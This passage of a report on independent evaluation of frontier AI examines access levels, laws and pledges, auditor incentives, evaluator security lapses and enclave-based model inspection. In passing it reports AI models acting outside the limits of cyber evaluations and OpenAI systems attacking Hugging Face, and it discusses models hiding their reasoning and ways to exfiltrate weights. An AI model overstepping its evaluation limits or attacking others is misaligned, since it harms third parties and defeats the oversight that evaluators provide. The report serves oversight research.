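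Developers may also treat a legal minimum as a maximum. A developer that now gives one evaluator eleven weeks of access might cite the rule and offer everyone only the required four. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring developers to publish a list of what they refused to provide.

Government evaluators with legal powers are in the strongest position because a developer can't replace them with a more lenient evaluator. They could also compare companies without worrying about losing access. But a government that wants its country's AI industry to beat foreign competitors may not welcome a damaging result. At the September unveiling of a government chatbot, President Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

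Governments can also be secretive. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release, and that only selected companies would know the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave feedback on a draft. Companies may well know which tests are practical, but the public can't judge whether they asked for easier ones.

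### How much can publication do?

Cotra thinks the field is putting too much effort into verifying companies' safety claims when those claims are still so vague. In Cotra's view, outside investigators should act more like scientists by forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

If one company finds a good way to monitor its agents, its competitors need enough detail to try it on their own systems. Cotra reports that private sharing between rival companies has been tried but is very difficult for social and legal reasons, so the companies mostly learn from each other's public papers and reports. Publication also gives access to scientists who don't work for an AI company. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everybody else, but they have much less to gain from faster progress.

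This argument is persuasive for information about safety, such as how a company monitors its agents. It is less persuasive for information about how to train better models, because the detail that lets an outsider check a claim may also let a competitor copy the method. Anthropic gave that reason for its redactions from METR's November assessment.

Publication could have exposed some of the errors that METR found through private access. The main flaw in Anthropic's staff survey was visible in the questions, and publishing those would not have helped any rival build a model. But it took METR's private questions to expose the false checklist answer about training. A strict version of Regulation FD for AI, which banned developers from telling evaluators anything they didn't tell the public, would probably have left that mistake in place.

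A recent release by OpenAI is a good example of what publication can achieve. On November 22, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the same quantity that fine-tuning reduces, averaged over the $N$ pieces of a text:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

If a model always gives a 50% probability to the piece that comes next, its loss is 0.69. At 55%, the loss is 0.60. Perplexity, the other common measure, is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss, so it falls from 2 to about 1.8.

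OpenAI published measurements of loss on its own code, and METR analyzed them before the end of the month in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. METR didn't need to work on-site at OpenAI to do this, and anyone can redo the calculation from the published figures. Readers can't check METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed the same way, because much of the evidence is secret.

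But outsiders can redo only the last step. They can't measure the losses without OpenAI's base models and the code it tested them on, and they can't search the training data for text that resembles that code. OpenAI also chose which measure to publish and when. A rule could require every developer to report the same figures on a schedule, as listed companies do with their accounts. An evaluator with private access could then check a sample of those figures.

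Even evaluators who believe in publication withhold some information. Cotra acknowledges that when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Redactions also limit what readers can see. Cotra still thinks careful readers could interpret the evidence about as well as she could, which is a good standard for other reports.

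### Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

An experiment with pollution auditors in India gives much better evidence on this question than anything in AI. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state of Gujarat required certain factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

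The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other people to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories responded by polluting less.

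Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully only where the new rules applied. Their reports depended on who paid them and whether anyone would check their work, so the old system's problem wasn't simply that it attracted dishonest people.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the most effect. This matters for AI because random assignment and central payment would be fairly easy to copy, but the repeat measurements would not. A second engineer can take another reading from the same chimney, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will deceive its developer next year.

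Regulators could test accredited evaluators by sometimes including, among their real assignments, a model with a hidden fault or a risk report with a deliberate error. Evaluators who often missed these would lose their accreditation, and those who raised too many false alarms might lose it too. The planted faults would need to look natural, which researchers still find hard to achieve. These tests would show whether an evaluator was competent and willing to report bad news, but they wouldn't directly test its final estimate of catastrophic risk.

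Another evaluator could also repeat part of a real assessment. Two competent teams might disagree about the overall danger, but they should agree on whether a survey had a missing answer or whether a monitor was switched off.

Random assignment wastes time when evaluators need months to get to know a company. METR spent eleven weeks on one assessment of Anthropic, even after reviewing the company several times. If a lottery chose a new team every quarter, each team would spend much of its time learning what the files meant. A lottery every three years would waste less time, but it would give evaluators and company staff longer to become friends. The lottery would also have to match skills to tasks, since an expert on biological weapons can't replace someone who studies activations.

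A compulsory fee on developers could fund the evaluations. If a regulator collected the fee and paid the evaluators, no developer could reward a favorable report with another contract. Evaluators could still hope for a job at the company, so the rules would also need to limit such hiring.

### What the law and the pledges require

As of December 2026, no law or pledge in force in the US or EU both guarantees evaluators deep access and requires that they be assigned and paid independently of the developer. The EU AI Act comes closest on access. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15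 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can use these legal powers when the information it has collected isn't enough to determine whether a company is complying, or to investigate Europe-wide risks, but not for routine inspections. It would still need people who could find useful information in a frontier model.

The EU's Code of Practice covers ordinary outside evaluations. It is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. According to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, signatories promise to give independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources. This access can include a model's internals and versions without safeguards "where appropriate".

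Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define what "appropriate" means in practice. It can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", which they interpret as corresponding to the three access levels. A developer and an evaluator could therefore use the same word to justify very different levels of access.

**American states** have concentrated on audits of companies' practices. Illinois goes furthest with Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July. The law requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

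In September, California added two laws about AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations and the other requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may conduct covered audits. OpenAI supported both laws. A software trade association opposed them because it feared California would create a separate system while national and international standards were still developing.

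A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This is useful, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A company could follow a weak safety policy perfectly and pass, even if its model could help someone make a virus. Registering auditors also doesn't solve the problem found in Gujarat, because a company may still be able to pick the most lenient auditor on the list.

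In **the White House accord** of September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to introduce internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the reports. The accord suggests that it may make sense to make these steps law later. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

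The companies agreed on dates at a meeting on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

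The pledge sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. They may also arrive a month before the company has any minimum standards for them to check. More seriously, each company will hire its own auditor, the same arrangement that failed badly in Gujarat. The AI companies may choose better auditors than the factories did because their choices will get far more attention, but the pledge doesn't require them to.

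### What could go wrong when outsiders get in

Developers have legitimate security concerns about giving evaluators access, though they sometimes cite security to avoid scrutiny. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It rates how much each kind of access could contribute to theft, tampering, accidental exposure and other harms.

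| Access | Some of the risks rated "high" |
|---|---|
| Sending questions and reading answers | Getting past the safeguards |
| Reading weights and activations | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| Changing weights, including fine-tuning | Tampering, removal of safeguards, harmful use |
| Training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods, accidental exposure |
| The computers that run the model | Stolen passwords, access that continues after it should have ended |

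The framework rates permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access overall, but fine-tuning is also one of the best ways to find out what a model can do. Part of the danger seems avoidable. Tampering harms customers only if the altered model reaches them, so an evaluator could work on a separate copy that the developer later deletes. The developer would still have to stop anyone from stealing a copy that no longer refused dangerous requests.

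These ratings are expert judgments, not measured frequencies, and the framework describes them as indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical. Google funded the work, and AI developers have an interest in making access look dangerous. But evaluators also took part, and the framework argues for secure access, not for keeping outsiders away. The framework doesn't cover access by government regulators.

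The clearest example it gives of a leak through outsiders is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and someone soon posted the whole model, including its weights, on a file-sharing network. Meta had sent out files that anyone could copy, so the case is a strong argument against distributing weights but a weak one against letting evaluators use them on the developer's servers.

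Evaluators have had security problems of their own. In August, METR (2026) described two incidents. In one, in March, a thief stole a key to a developer's public models from a researcher's personal cloud server and spent about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR was used to heavy traffic from its own tests, and the developer had donated the credits, so no bill revealed the theft.

In May, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public website. A bug could have let someone read unpublished test data, including some sensitive models' outputs that shouldn't have been in the database. An independent security researcher reported the bug. Attackers had probed the same part of the website, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. It believes neither incident exposed sensitive information to attackers.

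A month before the theft, METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) described good precautions, including annual security tests and automatic escalation of alerts unresolved after 12 hours. METR's internal barriers limited the damage because the researcher whose key was stolen had no access to sensitive models or data. METR has since hired a head of security and tightened its rules on using personal machines.

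More evaluators mean more chances of a leak. If each organization has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, ten independent organizations have about an 18% chance of at least one. Strict security standards would lower this risk, but small nonprofits may not be able to afford them. Large consulting firms can, but they are also more likely to do other business with the developers. Very strict standards could therefore make favoritism worse.

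Models can also act outside the intended limits of an evaluation. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had done this during cyber evaluations at two outside testing partners. Evaluators sometimes lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so they need somewhere secure to run it. A developer may have better facilities for this than an outside evaluator.

Evaluators also need to keep some information secret. If a developer sees the questions in a dangerous-capability test, its next model may learn the answers in training, even if nobody intended that. An evaluator who works on the developer's computers may also reveal which documents look suspicious, giving the company time to prepare an explanation. One partial solution is to publish old questions and keep new ones hidden. Another is to build a system in which neither side can see the other's secrets.

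### Studying a model without taking it away

A computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it, so whoever controls the machine can usually read the data. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this. A special processor keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area, called an enclave, that the machine's operator can't look into.

An evaluator could use an enclave to study a model's activations without receiving its weights:

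1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the model and analyze it.
2. The enclave loads the program. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Both sides check the signature and the fingerprint. If the program is the one they agreed on, the developer sends the key to its encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the key to its encrypted tests.
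4. The program runs the tests and calculates, for example, how strongly a probe for deception responds to each answer.
5. A filter releases the approved results and blocks everything else.

Access rules can hide the tests from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets an evaluator indirectly run any process on a model but not copy it.

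The filter is essential because a dishonest evaluator could write a program that outputs the weights disguised as test results. If a model has a trillion one-byte weights and the filter releases at most one megabyte a day, copying the whole model would take more than 2,700 years.

Activations would use up that allowance quickly. With 100 layers, 10,000 numbers per layer and two bytes per number, each token (a word or part of a word) produces two megabytes of activations. Half a million tokens, about the length of a few novels, would produce as much data as the weights. The evaluator therefore has to do the analysis inside the enclave and take out only the conclusions, such as a score for each answer.

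Limiting the size of the output doesn't protect small secrets. The number of layers in a model fits in a single byte, and a valuable training trick might fit in a paragraph. The developer would also have to inspect the output's content, which would let it block an embarrassing result by calling it confidential. A neutral person could settle such disputes, but both sides would have to trust that person, so confidential computing reduces the need for trust without removing it.

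*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, proposes combining enclaves with a standard interface for examining a model's internals and a controlled way to release results. The paper describes the underlying hardware as ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested. The proposed next step is a small pilot facility.

Charnock and colleagues were more cautious in January. They thought privacy-preserving tools would probably have to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations before evaluators could rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for instance, require all parties to be online at the same time. To train a natural language autoencoder, an evaluator would need to run copies of a frontier model inside the enclave for a long time, which is much harder than reading a probe.

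Attackers may also learn an enclave's secrets from outside it, for example by measuring how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses. The risk depends on who owns the machine. The evaluator's tests are more exposed if the developer owns it, and the weights are also at risk if a cloud company does. The 2026 design describes three ways to divide trust among these parties.

Both sides also need to know that the model they are examining is the one customers use. The processor can prove that the enclave loaded a particular file, but not that customers are using the same one. To show that, the developer would have to run its commercial service in enclaves too, or let the evaluator compare the file with the one on its production servers.

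On-site evaluation is a simpler alternative for some of this work. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called it the preferred format but considered it unfeasible at the time. Nineteen months later, METR had a workspace at Anthropic. On-site evaluators can use the developer's own tools without taking the weights off the premises, although the developer may be able to watch what they do.

It isn't yet clear how much enclaves would improve accuracy. In experiments so far, access to activations has helped less than its supporters hoped. Fine-tuning and control over the prompt have often revealed more, and a developer can offer both through an ordinary interface. Enclaves would be most valuable if tools for reading activations improve or if models become much better at hiding their reasoning. Because of GPT-6 Astra, some preparation for the second possibility seems worthwhile.

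An enclave also can't protect information shared in interviews. For those, evaluators will still need a confidentiality agreement and employees who feel free to talk.
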